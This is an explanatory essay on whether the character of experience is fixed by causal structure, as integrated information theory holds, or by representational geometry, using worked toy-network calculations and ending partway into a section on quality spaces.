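# Does causal structure or representational geometry fix what an experience is like?

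## The question and the concepts it needs

A conscious experience has a character, which differs between seeing red, seeing blue and hearing a bell. Several theories hold that this character is a structure, meaning a set of elements and the relations among them. Hendren, Grasso and colleagues (2026) write in *Can extrinsic methods reveal intrinsic structure?* that "all quality is structure". The theories disagree about which structure in a brain or a machine corresponds to the structure of experience. According to integrated information theory (IIT), which the neuroscientist Giulio Tononi introduced in 2004, it is the structure of causes and effects that the parts of a system have on one another. According to other theories, it is the pattern of similarities among the system's responses to different stimuli. On this view, the brain's response to red light corresponds to an experience of red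 because it resembles the response to orange light and differs greatly from the response to blue.

The disagreement matters most when two systems share one structure but not the other. For example, two networks might both respond similarly to red and orange but very differently to blue, with exactly the same degrees of similarity between colours. But they are wired differently, so a unit that influences its neighbours in one network has no such influence in the other. If either network has experiences at all, do the two share the structure of experience?

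### Presence and character

The proviso in that question separates the presence of experience, which is whether a system has any experience at all, from its character, which is what the experience is like, such as red or blue, extended, or brief. *Integrated information theory (IIT) 4.0* (Albantakis, Barbosa and colleagues, 2022) uses the standard phrase for presence, describing a conscious system as one for which "there is something it is like to be" that system. A person in dreamless sleep has no experience. If one person looks at a red wall and another looks at a blue wall, both have experience, but its character differs.

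Most experiments on consciousness have studied the presence of experience. Lee-Youngzie, Tsuchiya and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Mathematical Structure of Global Phenomenal Consciousness*, observe that researchers typically compare stimuli that people detect with stimuli they miss, or wakefulness with deep sleep, and look for what changes in the brain. Such a comparison can reveal which activity accompanies seeing something, but not why that activity accompanies seeing red rather than blue.

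IIT uses one quantity to identify where in a system experience is present and a separate structure to describe its character, or what it is like (Barrett, Milinkovic and colleagues 2026, *Integrated information theory*). It is less clear whether any account of presence can be combined with any account of character. Fleming and Shea, in *Quality space computations for consciousness*, describe this as the standard assumption in the field but argue against it, because some theories of presence have trouble accommodating some accounts of how similarity enters into experience. A theory might also deny that one of the two networks has any experience, in which case the networks can't share a character.

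Many theorists regard character as structural because people can say little about the look of red on its own but a good deal about how it relates to other colors, for instance that it is more like orange than blue. A single experience also has parts that are related to one another. *Consciousness as Intrinsic Structure* (2026) gives the example of a book and the hand that rests on it. Describing these parts and their relations seems to capture much of what the experience is like.

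### Units, activation patterns and wiring

A network consists of units, which are neurons in a brain and simple computing elements in an artificial network. At any moment each unit has an activation, a number such as a firing rate, and the activations of all the units together make up the network's state. An activation pattern is the list of activations of a chosen group of units in response to a stimulus. For living neurons, researchers often measure it by counting how many times each cell fires in a fixed period after the stimulus appears. In *Representational geometry*, Kriegeskorte and Kievit (2013) treat each pattern as a point in a space with one dimension per neuron, so the patterns of two neurons are points on a plane.

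Wiring determines which units can influence which. In a feedforward network, influence runs only from input to output and never returns to a unit it has left. A recurrent network has loops. *Going in circles is the way forward* (van Bergen and Kriegeskorte, 2020) distinguishes lateral connections, through which an area's output affects that same area at the next step, from feedback connections, through which an area affects one nearer the input. The primate visual cortex has loops both within local circuits and between areas.

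Any recurrent network that runs for a fixed number of steps can be unrolled into a feedforward network by giving each time step its own layer. For example, two recurrently connected units that run for three steps become three layers of two units each, with the original connections copied between successive layers. The two networks are functionally equivalent, meaning that they give the same outputs for the same inputs. *Are Deep Neural Networks Adequate Behavioural Models of Human Visual Perception?* (2023) therefore treats the two as differing in implementation but not in what they can compute.

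Van Bergen and Kriegeskorte stress that the equivalence has practical limits. A recurrent network reuses its connections on every cycle and can keep running when a hard image needs more time. Its unrolled version has a fixed depth and needs a separate physical copy of each connection for each step, which may be more than a brain or a computer can hold.

### From activation patterns to a dissimilarity matrix

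An invented example shows how researchers turn activation patterns into a geometry. A network has two units, A and B, and an experimenter counts how often each fires after a coloured light comes on.

| Light | Unit A | Unit B |
|---|---|---|
| Red | 2 | 1 |
| Orange | 2 | 6 |
| Blue | 14 | 6 |

The simplest measure of how much two patterns differ is the Euclidean distance, the length of the straight line between their points. The experimenter subtracts one pattern from the other unit by unit, squares the differences, adds them and takes the square root:

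- red and orange: √((2 − 2)² + (6 − 1)²) = √25 = 5
- orange and blue: √((14 − 2)² + (6 − 6)²) = √144 = 12
- red and blue: √((14 − 2)² + (6 − 1)²) = √169 = 13

These distances fill the dissimilarity matrix:

| | Red | Orange | Blue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red | 0 | 5 | 13 |
| Orange | 5 | 0 | 12 |
| Blue | 13 | 12 | 0 |

The network's representational geometry for these stimuli is the arrangement of points whose distances such a table lists. A zero off the diagonal would mean that the units respond identically to two of the lights. Because the table is symmetric, three stimuli give three pairwise distances, and *n* stimuli give *n*(*n* − 1)/2. A set of 118 object images, the number used in one brain-imaging study that Fleming and Shea discuss, gives 6,903.

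Researchers can choose other measures of distance. A popular one is the correlation distance, which is 1 minus the correlation between two patterns across the units and ignores the overall level of activity. It would be useless for a network with two units, because the correlation between two pairs of numbers, when it is defined, is always 1 or −1.

Representational similarity analysis (RSA) compares two systems by correlating their dissimilarity matrices. Suppose another network has distances of 3 between red and orange, 5 between orange and blue, and 7 between red and blue. The Pearson correlation between the lists 5, 12, 13 and 3, 5, 7 is about 0.92. A rank correlation, which uses only the order of the distances, is exactly 1, because both networks place red and orange closest together and red and blue furthest apart. Kriegeskorte and Kievit note that researchers often use the rank version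 when they cannot assume a linear relation between the distances in the two systems. Real studies need many more stimuli, because three distances can easily correlate by chance.

Two tables can be perfectly correlated without being identical, because doubling every distance in one network would leave both correlations unchanged. The two networks in the opening question match more strictly, with every distance in one equal to the corresponding distance in the other.

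### What the comparison ignores

RSA can compare a model with a brain without pairing the model's units with neurons or recording channels, which makes it practical but also limits what it can reveal. Comparing activity patterns directly would require that pairing, and *Representational similarity analysis* (2008), the paper that introduced the method, identifies this as a central difficulty in testing models against brain data. RSA instead compares matrices of distances between activity patterns, whose rows and columns stand for stimuli.

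The matrix therefore leaves out which unit does what. Consider another invented network, with units C and D:

| Light | Unit C | Unit D |
|---|---|---|
| Red | 4.4 | 2.2 |
| Orange | 0.4 | 5.2 |
| Blue | 7.6 | 14.8 |

The distances are again 5, 12 and 13. In the original network, A responds equally to red and orange, and B responds equally to orange and blue. Neither C nor D responds equally to any two lights. Rotating and shifting the whole arrangement of A and B's patterns produces those of C and D, which leaves the distances between points unchanged. Klabunde, Schumacher and colleagues (2023) note in *Similarity of Neural Network Models* that reflections and reorderings of the neurons also preserve Euclidean distance. Most similarity measures ignore reordering by design, since researchers usually regard the numbering of neurons as arbitrary.

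The matrix also leaves out what causes each unit's activity, because it was calculated only from activations. Unit B's count of 6 for blue light might result from the light directly, from A's influence on B, or from a loop through both units, and the distances would be the same in every case. The distances also don't show the rule by which activity changes from one moment to the next. *Fast dynamical similarity analysis* (2025) offers a method for distinguishing systems with similar geometry but different dynamics, a difference that purely geometric measures can miss.

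Looking at outputs would not fill the gap. Klabunde and colleagues point out that two networks can give similar outputs while their internal patterns differ. An unrolled network also gives the same outputs as its recurrent original without its loops.

### Causal structure and the transition probability matrix

An experimenter can find out which units in a network influence which others by changing the units directly. On the interventionist account of causation, A influences B if changing A, while everything else stays fixed, changes what B does next or how likely B is to do it. The network's causal architecture is the full set of these influences.

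*PyPhi* (Mayner, Marshall and colleagues, 2017), which describes software for IIT's calculations, sets out a procedure for capturing these influences. The experimenter puts the network into each of its possible states in turn, lets it run for one step and records the next state. If the units behave partly at random, each starting state needs many trials. The results form a transition probability matrix, which has a row for each starting state, a column for each next state, and in each cell the probability of passing from one to the other.

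*System Integrated Information* (2022) writes these probabilities as p(next state | do(current state)). The vertical bar means "given", and "do", a notation from the computer scientist Judea Pearl, means that the experimenter sets the current state rather than waiting for it to occur.

Take two units that can be on (1) or off (0). At each step, each unit adopts the state that the other had a moment before, with a probability of 0.9, and otherwise adopts the opposite state. The matrix is as follows, with A's state before B's:

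| State imposed | Next: 0,0 | Next: 1,0 | Next: 0,1 | Next: 1,1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0,0 | 0.81 | 0.09 | 0.09 | 0.01 |
| 1,0 | 0.09 | 0.01 | 0.81 | 0.09 |
| 0,1 | 0.09 | 0.81 | 0.01 | 0.09 |
| 1,1 | 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.09 | 0.81 |

If the experimenter turns A on and B off, the most likely next state is A off and B on, with a probability of 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81. We can multiply the probabilities because IIT assumes that, given the current state of the whole network, the units' next states are independent of one another, so no unit influences another within a single step.

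Comparing rows shows how the network is wired. The top two rows differ only in the state imposed on A. Turning A on raises the probability that B will be on at the next step from 0.1 to 0.9, so A influences B. The probability that A will be on stays at 0.1, so A does not influence its own next state. Mayner and colleagues therefore treat the matrix as a complete specification of the network, and their software accepts a separate list of connections only to speed up the calculation.

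IIT derives a "cause-effect structure" from this matrix. Barrett and colleagues warn against confusing that structure with the physical interactions among the components.

### Observing responses and intervening on units

Presenting a coloured light is also an intervention, but on the network's input, so the experimenter observes only the states that the light produces. Building a transition probability matrix requires intervening on the units, including by putting the network into states that no stimulus would produce.

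The difference matters even in a deterministic network of two units, A and B. In one such network, each unit adopts the other's previous state, and in another, each unit keeps its own. If a bright light turns both units on and darkness turns both off, an observer who sees only these two states cannot tell the networks apart, because neither changes from one step to the next. But if an experimenter turns A on and B off, the units swap states in the first network and keep them in the second.

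Observation can also suggest influences that do not exist. When a lamp drives both A and B, their activations rise and fall together even if neither unit affects the other. Setting A independently of the lamp removes this correlation. IIT's procedure also gives every possible starting state equal weight, however rarely the network would reach it on its own, so that influences from earlier moments do not distort the result.

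According to *Computing Integrated Information* (2016), one advantage of intervention is that it yields probabilities even for states that nobody could observe. But a unit whose activation can vary continuously has infinitely many possible states, and no experimenter can impose them all, so the paper proposes working from a probability model fitted to observed data instead. With on/off units the number of states is finite but doubles with each added unit, so ten units have 1,024 states and a matrix of more than a million cells. Albantakis and colleagues demonstrate IIT's mathematics on very small simulated networks and accept that in practice a causal model will be incomplete.

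## Integrated information theory: experience as cause-effect structure

IIT describes physical systems with the transition probability matrix, but its argument begins with experience. Neuroscientists have learned a good deal about how brains recognise people, pursue goals and make decisions. In *Integrated Information Theory: A Consciousness-First Approach to What Exists*, Giulio Tononi and Melanie Boly (2025) argue that none of this knowledge would lead us to suspect that experience accompanies the activity if we did not already know it from our own case. They therefore begin with what every experience has in common and ask what a physical system would need to match it.

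### From axioms to postulates

IIT's axioms are properties that its proponents take to be true of every conceivable experience. The "zeroth" axiom is that experience exists, which nobody can coherently doubt, because the doubt would itself be an experience. To illustrate the other five, Albantakis and colleagues describe someone who wakes from dreamless sleep and sees a white wall, a bed and their own body. The experience exists for that person (intrinsicality), and it is this experience and no other (information). The left and right sides of the scene belong to one experience (integration). The experience has a border, since it includes the scene in front of the person but not the wall behind their head (exclusion). It has parts that are related to each other, such as the body and the bed it lies on (composition).

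Each axiom is supposed to survive any attempt to imagine a counterexample. To test integration, Tononi and Boly try to conceive of an experience with two independent parts, a flash and a bang. They argue that a person who experiences both has a single "flashbang" experience, while if one person experiences the flash and another the bang, there are two experiences, each of them a whole. Many familiar features of experience fail the test. People can imagine experiences without a sense of self, emotion, or even space or time, and some people have them in dreams, in meditation or under drugs. IIT classifies such features as accidental and has to explain them by the particular structure of the experiences that have them.

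To turn the axioms into physical requirements, IIT defines physical existence operationally. A thing exists physically if it can "take and make a difference", meaning that other things can change it and it can change other things. Much of IIT's disagreement with other structural theories comes from this definition. If physical existence consists in having causes and effects, then the physical counterpart of an experience must be a structure of causes and effects. A pattern of activity then matters only for its causes and effects.

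The restated axioms are IIT's postulates:

| Axiom | What the physical system must have |
|---|---|
| Existence | Units with causes and effects |
| Intrinsicality | Causes and effects within the system itself |
| Information | One specific cause state and one specific effect state |
| Integration | A cause and effect that belong to the units as a whole, so that cutting the system into parts loses something |
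| Exclusion | A definite set of units, the one that is most irreducible |
| Composition | Causes and effects of its subsets of units, with overlaps among them |

Composition gives an experience its character, while all the other postulates identify the systems that have experience. Albantakis and colleagues propose an "explanatory identity" in which every property of an experience corresponds one to one, "with no additional ingredients", to a property of the system's cause-effect structure. If they are right, that structure fixes the character of the experience, which does not further depend on what the system does, what its states represent in the outside world or how its responses to different stimuli compare.

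### Intrinsic information

The calculation is easiest to follow in a very small system, such as the two-unit network of the previous section, in which A and B copy each other. In this version there is no noise, and both units are ON.

IIT first measures how strongly the current state determines each possible next state:

intrinsic effect information = p(next | now) × log₂ [ p(next | now) / p(next) ]

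Here p(next | now) comes from the transition probability matrix, and p(next) is the average of that probability over all possible starting states. The first factor, selectivity, is high when the current state leads to one outcome rather than several. The logarithm, which IIT calls informativeness, measures how far the current state raises the probability of that outcome above chance.

When A and B are both ON, they will both be ON at the next step with probability 1. The chance value is 1/4, because only one of the four starting states leads to that state. The intrinsic effect information is therefore 1 × log₂(1 ÷ 1/4) = 2 ibits (intrinsic bits, IIT's unit).

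The formula for causes looks backwards:

intrinsic cause information = p(past | now) × log₂ [ p(now | past) / p(now) ]

Bayes' rule gives the first factor, with equal weight on every possible past state. Only "both ON" can have led to "both ON", so the cause side also comes to 2 ibits. If several past or next states are possible, IIT selects the past state and the next state with the highest values. In the loop, "both ON" is the only possible state in each case.

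Noise quickly reduces intrinsic information. In the noisy version of the loop, where "both ON" follows itself with a probability of 0.81, the intrinsic effect information is only 0.81 × log₂(0.81 ÷ 0.25), or about 1.37 ibits. In *System Integrated Information*, a network of four error-free units has 4 ibits on both the cause and effect sides. When one unit goes to its expected state only 60 percent of the time, both values drop to 1.95 ibits.

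When one of the four units has the same input-output rule as another, two different past states could have produced the present one, so selectivity on the cause side falls to 1/2 and intrinsic cause information falls to 1.5 ibits. Adding units to a system can therefore raise its intrinsic information, by allowing a larger departure from chance, or lower it, by spreading the probability over more states.

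### Cutting the system

The integration postulate requires the system to have its cause and effect as a whole. To test this, IIT cuts the system into parts and measures the loss. Cutting a connection means replacing it with noise, so that the receiving unit behaves as though the sending unit were equally likely to be ON or OFF. The loss on the effect side is:

φ(effect) = p(next | now) × log₂ [ p(next | now) / p_cut(next | now) ]

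The cause side has a matching formula, IIT sets any negative value to zero, and the smaller of the two losses counts.

Cutting A's influence on B leaves B with an even chance of being ON, while A is still certain to be ON. The probability that both are ON therefore falls from 1 to 1/2, a loss of 1 × log₂(1 ÷ 1/2) = 1 ibit. The cause side gives the same result, and so does cutting B's influence on A. Cutting both connections lowers the probability to 1/4, a loss of 2 ibits.

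System phi, written φs, is the loss at the system's weakest point. To find that point, IIT divides the loss from each cut by the number of connections the cut could sever in a system of that size, whether or not those connections exist, and takes the cut with the smallest result. Without this division, separating a single unit would often count as the weakest point, even in a system of two large groups with few connections between them. In the loop, each one-way cut loses 1 ibit and could sever one connection, and the two-way cut loses 2 ibits and could sever two, so all three tie. Albantakis and colleagues break such ties by choosing the cut with the largest undivided loss, which gives the loop a system phi of 2 ibits rather than 1.

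The cuts are directional because influence can run in only one direction. Suppose that A affects B but B does not affect A. Cutting in both directions would remove A's effect on B and make the pair look integrated. Cutting only from B to A removes nothing, so system phi is zero. For the same reason, every purely feedforward network has a system phi of zero.

Weak links lower system phi in a graded way. *System Integrated Information* compares networks of four noisy units. In a symmetrical network, 48.1 percent of the intrinsic information is integrated. In a network where three units connect strongly with one another but weakly with the fourth, 10.0 percent is integrated.

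### Finding the complex

A brain contains an enormous number of overlapping sets of neurons, many of which would have some integrated information. Under the exclusion postulate, a set has experience only if its system phi is higher than that of every set it overlaps. IIT calls such a set a complex. In the loop, the candidates are A, B and the pair. Neither unit affects its own next state, so neither has intrinsic information on its own, and the pair is the complex.

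A complex can be part of a larger set of units that also interacts as a whole. Albantakis and colleagues describe a network of six units with a system phi of 0.15 ibits, in which a group of four has a system phi of 0.27 ibits. Because its value is higher, the group of four is the complex, and the other two units are background conditions for it.

An eight-unit network in *System Integrated Information* shows how the borders arise. Five of its units are strongly connected in a ring. Any two, three or four neighbours from the ring have low system phi, because they can always be cut without severing a strong connection. Adding the fifth unit closes the ring and raises system phi to 0.12, and the five units become a complex. But a separate unit with a strong connection to itself has a higher system phi, 0.49, even though it has no parts that could give it a rich structure.

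### Distinctions and relations

IIT derives the cause-effect structure of a complex by evaluating every subset of its units. This means finding the units whose past state the subset's current state most irreducibly points to, and the units whose next state it most irreducibly determines. A subset with both an irreducible cause and an irreducible effect specifies a distinction. The distinction's integrated information, φd, is the smaller of the integrated information values for its cause and its effect.

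Unit A, for example, is ON, which guarantees that B will be ON next, against a chance probability of 1/2. The effect of A on B is therefore 1 × log₂(1 ÷ 1/2) = 1 ibit. A has no influence on its own next state, so if we know only that A is ON, the probability that both units will be ON next is 1/2, against a chance probability of 1/4. The effect of A on the pair is therefore 1/2 × log₂(1/2 ÷ 1/4) = 0.5 ibits. IIT keeps the larger value, the effect on B alone. Likewise, the cause of A being ON is that B was ON, and its value is also 1 ibit.

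A and B together specify no distinction. The pair determines the next state of both units, but only through A's effect on B and B's effect on A. A cut that separates these two influences while preserving each one leaves the probability at 1, and log₂ 1 is zero.

| Subset | Cause | Effect | Integrated information |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | B was ON | B will be ON | 1 ibit |
| B | A was ON | A will be ON | 1 ibit |
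| A and B | None of its own | None of its own | 0 |

IIT also requires each distinction to agree with the cause and effect states of the complex as a whole. Both distinctions meet this requirement, because "both ON" is the complex's cause state and its effect state.

Distinctions stand in a relation when their causes or effects include the same unit in the same state. The cause and the effect of a single distinction can also overlap, in which case IIT calls the overlap a self-relation. The value of a relation, φr, comes from spreading each distinction's integrated information evenly over the different units in its cause and effect:

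φr = number of shared units × the smallest value of [ φd ÷ number of different units in the distinction's cause and effect ]

A's distinction has B ON as both cause and effect, so it has a self-relation worth 1 × (1 ÷ 1) = 1 ibit. B's distinction also has a self-relation worth 1 ibit. The two distinctions are not related to each other, because A's distinction concerns only B, while B's concerns only A. Structure Phi, written Φ, is the sum of the values of all distinctions and relations. Here, two distinctions and two self-relations, each worth 1 ibit, give Φ = 4 ibits. In IIT, this total is the quantity of consciousness, and the arrangement of distinctions and relations is its character.

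Albantakis and colleagues analyze a one-way ring of six units, each of which copies the unit before it with a probability of about 0.98. They report a structure Phi of 7.65 ibits when only the first unit is ON. Each unit specifies one distinction of about 0.956 ibits, with the preceding unit as its cause and the following unit as its effect. Because the cause and effect are different units, there are no self-relations. Relations can arise only between the distinctions of units two steps apart, since the unit between them is the effect of one and the cause of the other.

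A relation counts only if both distinctions put the middle unit in the same state, which happens for four of the six pairs. Each relation contributes 0.478, half of 0.956, so the total is 6 × 0.956 + 4 × 0.478 = 7.65. If all six units were ON, all six pairs would agree, so the same wiring would have two more relations in its cause-effect structure, and the same formulas would give a total of about 8.6.

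Richer wiring has a much larger effect. Albantakis and colleagues also analyse six units with varied, partly overlapping inputs and outputs. Subsets of several units now have their own causes and effects. The network specifies 27 distinctions and more than 1.5 million relations, and its structure Phi is 11,452 ibits.

Silent units can contribute too. In the two-unit loop with both units OFF, each unit's silence guarantees the other's silence at the next step, and all the values are the same as before. IIT therefore distinguishes an inactive unit, which is silent but could fire, from an inactivated one, which can't fire. In a five-unit example from Albantakis and colleagues, the complex starts with 23 distinctions and a structure Phi of 22.26. Switching one active unit OFF leaves 23 distinctions, though some now have different causes or effects, and lowers structure Phi somewhat. Fixing that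 unit permanently OFF would look the same in a recording of activity at that moment, but it removes the unit from the complex, and the remaining four units specify 14 distinctions with a structure Phi of 3.35.

### Space as a structure of overlaps

None of this yet explains why an experience has one character rather than another. To explain that, IIT's proponents describe a kind of experience as precisely as introspection allows, then look for a network whose cause-effect structure has the same form.

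They began with space. A clear sky looks extended whether it is blue or black and whether or not it contains stars, so extendedness is a feature in its own right. Introspection can also partly take it apart, as it cannot with colour. Andrew Haun and Tononi published the account in 2019, and *Consciousness as Intrinsic Structure* gives a recent summary. The parts of experienced space are "spots", regions of any size that a person can pick out by attention. Four properties make them spatial:

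- **Reflexivity:** each spot overlaps itself, or "points to" itself.
- **Inclusion:** spots contain smaller spots and lie within larger ones.
- **Connection:** neighbouring spots partly overlap, and the overlap is itself a spot.
- **Fusion:** two connected spots make up a larger spot that contains both and nothing else.

In a causal structure, a distinction is reflexive if it has its cause and its effect over the same units. Both distinctions in the two-unit loop are reflexive, but the loop is too small to have the other three properties. A longer row of units with connections in both directions has all four. In a row of units A to G, for example, the subsets CDE and EFG each have their cause and effect over their own units. The two overlap at E, and CDEFG contains both and nothing more. In this scheme, the distance between two spots corresponds to the smallest spot that is connected to both.

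Barrett and colleagues explain why a grid yields this pattern. Any cut through an unbroken group of neighbouring units severs direct connections and loses information about what comes next. A group with a gap can be split there without losing information, so it contributes nothing as a whole. A row of seven units has 127 subsets, of which 28 are unbroken runs. In a two-dimensional grid, the overlaps among unbroken groups have the same topology as the overlaps among the spots in a visual field. Theorists can establish this without calculating structure Phi, because they only need to know which groups lose information when cut.

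Much of the visual cortex has grid-like wiring, and neuroscientists usually describe it as a map in which neighbouring neurons respond to neighbouring parts of the scene. Tononi and Boly accept that the map is useful but deny that it explains why space feels extended, since people also experience space in dreams, when there is no scene to map. They also argue that coordinates don't explain this. A device can locate targets using pairs of numbers and compute the distance between any two when required, but in visual experience all the locations and distances are present at once, whether or not anyone uses them.

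One could object that inclusion, overlap and fusion are textbook notions from the mathematics of regions, so it is no surprise that a grid satisfies them. Tononi and Boly answer that the properties come from introspection and that the mathematics of space is an abstraction from spatial experience. Their answer explains where they got the list but doesn't show that only a causal structure could satisfy it, since any other structure whose parts overlapped in the same way would match the description equally well. The argument for a causal structure in particular rests on the postulates.

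### Time and objects

Comolatti and colleagues' 2025 account of time uses the same method. A person who hears a melody experiences a short stretch of it as present, with the latest note at one end and slightly earlier notes receding towards the other. *Consciousness as Intrinsic Structure* calls the parts of this extended present "moments". Like spots, moments include one another, connect and fuse, but each moment points away from itself, from the *now* towards the *then*.

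The causal counterpart is a distinction whose cause and effect are over different units, as in the six-unit ring. IIT derives the full pattern from directed grids, in which influence runs one way along a line of units. For example, the subset CDE might have its cause over D and E and its effect over C and D. When the effect of one moment overlaps the cause of another, the overlap orders them, so a person experiences one as coming before the other.

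On this account, the experience of flow is a static structure. Tononi and Boly suggest that a set of neurons in a state lasting perhaps 30 milliseconds could support an experience that spans a second or more. They acknowledge that, unlike for space, there is no clear evidence yet about which part of the brain is responsible. They expect to find directed grids in areas that handle sequences, such as those for speech and music.

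The theory's account of how we experience objects is less developed. A reader sees a particular mark on the page and also sees it as an instance of the letter S. *Consciousness as Intrinsic Structure* describes this experience as a hierarchy that binds a particular configuration of features to a general concept. It predicts that tree-like networks, such as those along the brain's object-recognition pathway, will have a cause-effect structure that matches this hierarchy.

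### Colour

IIT so far explains least about colour, the example that opened the discussion of the two networks. Unlike a region of space, the redness of red has no parts that people can find, so there is no description of it to match with a cause-effect structure.

*Consciousness as Intrinsic Structure* proposes to work in the opposite direction, from the neural substrate to the experience. It argues that if the identity holds for space, time and objects, it should also hold for colour, and the structure of the substrate could reveal what introspection can't. The paper conjectures that a colour corresponds to a "kernel", a substructure derived from a small, tightly interconnected group of units. The candidate groups in the brain are small columns of colour-sensitive cells that recur across the visual cortex. Nobody has yet worked out what a kernel's distinctions and relations would be, or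 how a kernel for red would differ from one for blue. The paper describes the proposal as a proof of concept and an open research programme.

According to Tononi and Boly, experiences resemble each other to the extent that their cause-effect structures do. Red would look more like orange than like blue because its structure is closer to that of orange. The similarities among colours would then follow from what each colour is like on its own, and IIT would have to predict them from the kernels.

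### An earlier geometry of integrated information

An earlier version of IIT was more openly geometric. In 2009 David Balduzzi and Tononi published *Qualia: the geometry of integrated information*, which identified an experience with a shape in a space that has one axis for every possible state of the complex. Each point is a repertoire, which assigns a probability to each state. A set of connections within the complex, together with its current state, determines how probable each previous state was, and so specifies a point. Adding a connection to the set moves the point, and the arrows marking all such moves form the shape.

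Using distances and shapes therefore doesn't by itself distinguish IIT from its rivals. In the space that Kriegeskorte and Kievit describe, each point is an activation pattern, and the distances compare responses to different stimuli. In Balduzzi and Tononi's space, each point represents what a set of causal mechanisms implies about the past, and the whole shape belongs to a system in a single state, so two networks with identical activation patterns could produce different shapes. IIT 4.0 replaces the arrows with distinctions and relations, but its structure still comes from how the units can affect one another.

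### Disputes over the axioms

Many critics have started with the axioms, since the theory claims to derive everything from them. Tim Bayne argued in 2018 that some of the axioms are not self-evident and that others are too weak to constrain a theory of consciousness. Barrett and colleagues, who are broadly sympathetic to IIT, consider exclusion the only axiom that is not obvious from introspection, though they find it a reasonable assumption.

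Exclusion also creates a problem within the theory because it makes the presence of experience depend on things outside the system, as the philosopher Hedda Hassel Mørch pointed out in 2019. If someone connects new units to a complex and the enlarged set has a higher system phi, the original set is no longer a complex, even if nothing within it has changed. That seems to conflict with intrinsicality, according to which an experience exists for itself. Barrett and colleagues reply that intrinsicality only requires experience to be independent of an outside observer's point of view, so outside matter may still affect it. Their reading removes the contradiction, but it makes intrinsicality a weaker requirement than the phrase "for itself" suggests.

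Someone who accepts all the axioms need not accept the postulates. Few people would deny that an experience is a whole, but it takes several further decisions to get from there to a particular way of cutting networks and dividing the losses. For example, the unity of experience doesn't determine the right way to break the tie in the two-unit loop. IIT's principle that a system exists no more than it does across its weakest link might suggest a system phi of 1 ibit. But IIT breaks the tie with another principle, that "what exists is what exists the most", and arrives at 2.

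Albantakis and colleagues describe the step from axioms to postulates as an inference to a good explanation rather than a deduction, to be judged by its scope, simplicity and success in prediction. This is a reasonable way to defend a scientific theory, but it means the certainty of the axioms does not carry over to the formulas. Support for the claim that the character of experience is a cause-effect structure has to come from what the claim explains.

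### The cost of calculation and the problem of definition

The structure soon becomes impossible to calculate as a network grows beyond toy size. A complex of *n* on/off units can specify up to 2ⁿ − 1 distinctions, and *N* distinctions can have up to 2ᴺ − 1 relations among them. Six units allow 63 distinctions and about nine billion billion relations. Ten units allow 1,023 distinctions and a number of relations with more than 300 digits. A shortcut gives the total value of the relations without listing them, which helps with calculating structure Phi, but finding the distinctions still requires searching through subsets and cuts. *Consciousness as Intrinsic Structure* describes the calculation as still "computationally prohibitive".

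A quantity can be real even if it is hard to compute, but Barrett and colleagues raise a more serious problem: IIT's quantities are not well defined for real physical systems. The formulas need the probability of the next state given only the present one. In the descriptions of the brain that modellers normally use, the next state also depends on earlier states, so the matrix of probabilities that IIT starts from is not unique. IIT also gives every state equal weight, which makes no sense for a continuous quantity with no precise upper or lower limit, such as a neuron's voltage.

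The choice of units adds to the difficulty. IIT requires a search over every way of dividing a system into units, time steps and states, and selects the division with the highest system phi. Albantakis and colleagues mention units as small as atoms or as large as brain regions. A neuron might have two states, depending on whether it fires within a tenth of a second, or as many as 256, depending on how often it fires. Barrett and colleagues report that nobody has investigated how to carry out such a search or computed IIT's quantities for any realistic model of a physical system. Researchers describe some measures taken from brain recordings as approximations of Phi, but Barrett and colleagues consider them only proxies, because no one can say how far they are from the true value.

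As a result, nobody has derived the cause-effect structure of an actual human experience and compared it with what the person reports. The accounts of space and time avoid part of the difficulty because they depend only on the general form of a grid. They show that an idealised network has the right kind of structure, but not that the visual cortex has it at the scale of units that IIT would select.

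### Aaronson's grid

The best-known objection to IIT came from the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, who argued on his blog in 2014 that the theory attributes consciousness to very simple devices. Barrett and colleagues describe one such case, a flat grid of logic gates, each connected to its nearest neighbours. As the grid grows, its Phi rises without limit, even if every gate is inactive, so on IIT a large enough grid would be more conscious than any human. Aaronson held that a theory of consciousness should at least agree with us about the clearest cases, and he regarded a grid like this as clearly not conscious.

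Tononi replied in the same year and accepted the conclusion. He advised Aaronson to stare at a blank wall, which gives an experience of extended space with hardly anything in it. The parts of the cortex that seem to support this experience are grids, and Tononi saw no reason why a grid of neurons could support such an experience but a grid of other components could not.

He also distrusted the intuition behind the objection. The cerebellum, at the back of the brain, offers some support for that distrust, because few people would have guessed its role in consciousness from its number of neurons. According to Tononi and Boly, it has four times as many neurons as the cortex, yet extensive damage to it does not directly affect consciousness.

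Tononi's blank-wall argument relies on the grid-like wiring that the visual cortex shares with the other grid. The visual cortex belongs to a living brain that we already know to be conscious, and its wiring is one of many features that might matter. The argument shows that IIT treats the two cases consistently, but it would persuade only someone who already thought the wiring was the relevant feature.

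Barrett and colleagues offer a different defence. They propose describing consciousness along several dimensions, including average Phi over time, how much the contents change and how complex the structure is. An inactive grid would have high average Phi, but its contents would not change and its structure would have very little complexity. They conclude that an inactive grid of any size would have only a minimal experience of empty space.

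This makes the result easier to accept, but it departs from the theory as its proponents state it. Albantakis and colleagues identify structure Phi with the quantity of consciousness. They also hold that a system whose state never changes may still be "phenomenally quite 'alive'", because experience depends on what a system is rather than on what happens in it. So on their view, a lack of change would not make the grid any less conscious at a given moment.

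The objection is about whether a system has experience, and how much, but it also affects what IIT can claim about the character of experience. If experience is identical to a certain kind of cause-effect structure, then anything with that structure must have the experience, so someone who is sure that the grid feels nothing has to reject the identity. They could still accept a weaker view, that cause-effect structure determines what experience is like in creatures we have other reasons to consider conscious. Barrett and colleagues similarly distinguish "strong" IIT, which makes the identity universal, from "weak" IIT, which looks for properties of the brain that help to explain experience in particular circumstances. On the weaker view, a difference in wiring could still change the character of a person's experience, but showing that it does would take evidence about brains.

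## Structural theories that read experience from representational geometry

Colour is hard for IIT to explain because nobody can find parts in the redness of red. Theories that start from similarity don't need such parts, because they characterise a colour by its relations to other colours. People can judge these relations, and researchers can measure them.

### Quality spaces

A quality space is an arrangement of experiences in which more similar experiences lie closer together. Psychologists had been charting such spaces for more than a century when the philosophers Austen Clark and David Rosenthal made them part of a theory of what experience is like. Kleiner (2024), in *Towards a structural turn in consciousness science*, counts theirs as the pioneering work behind the mathematical approaches now spreading through the field. Clark suggested that one could at best define orange as a reddish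 yellow, equally similar to red and to yellow and complementary to turquoise. One would define red, yellow and turquoise in the same way. On this view, a colour's relations to other colours determine what it is, and it has no private quality beyond these relations.

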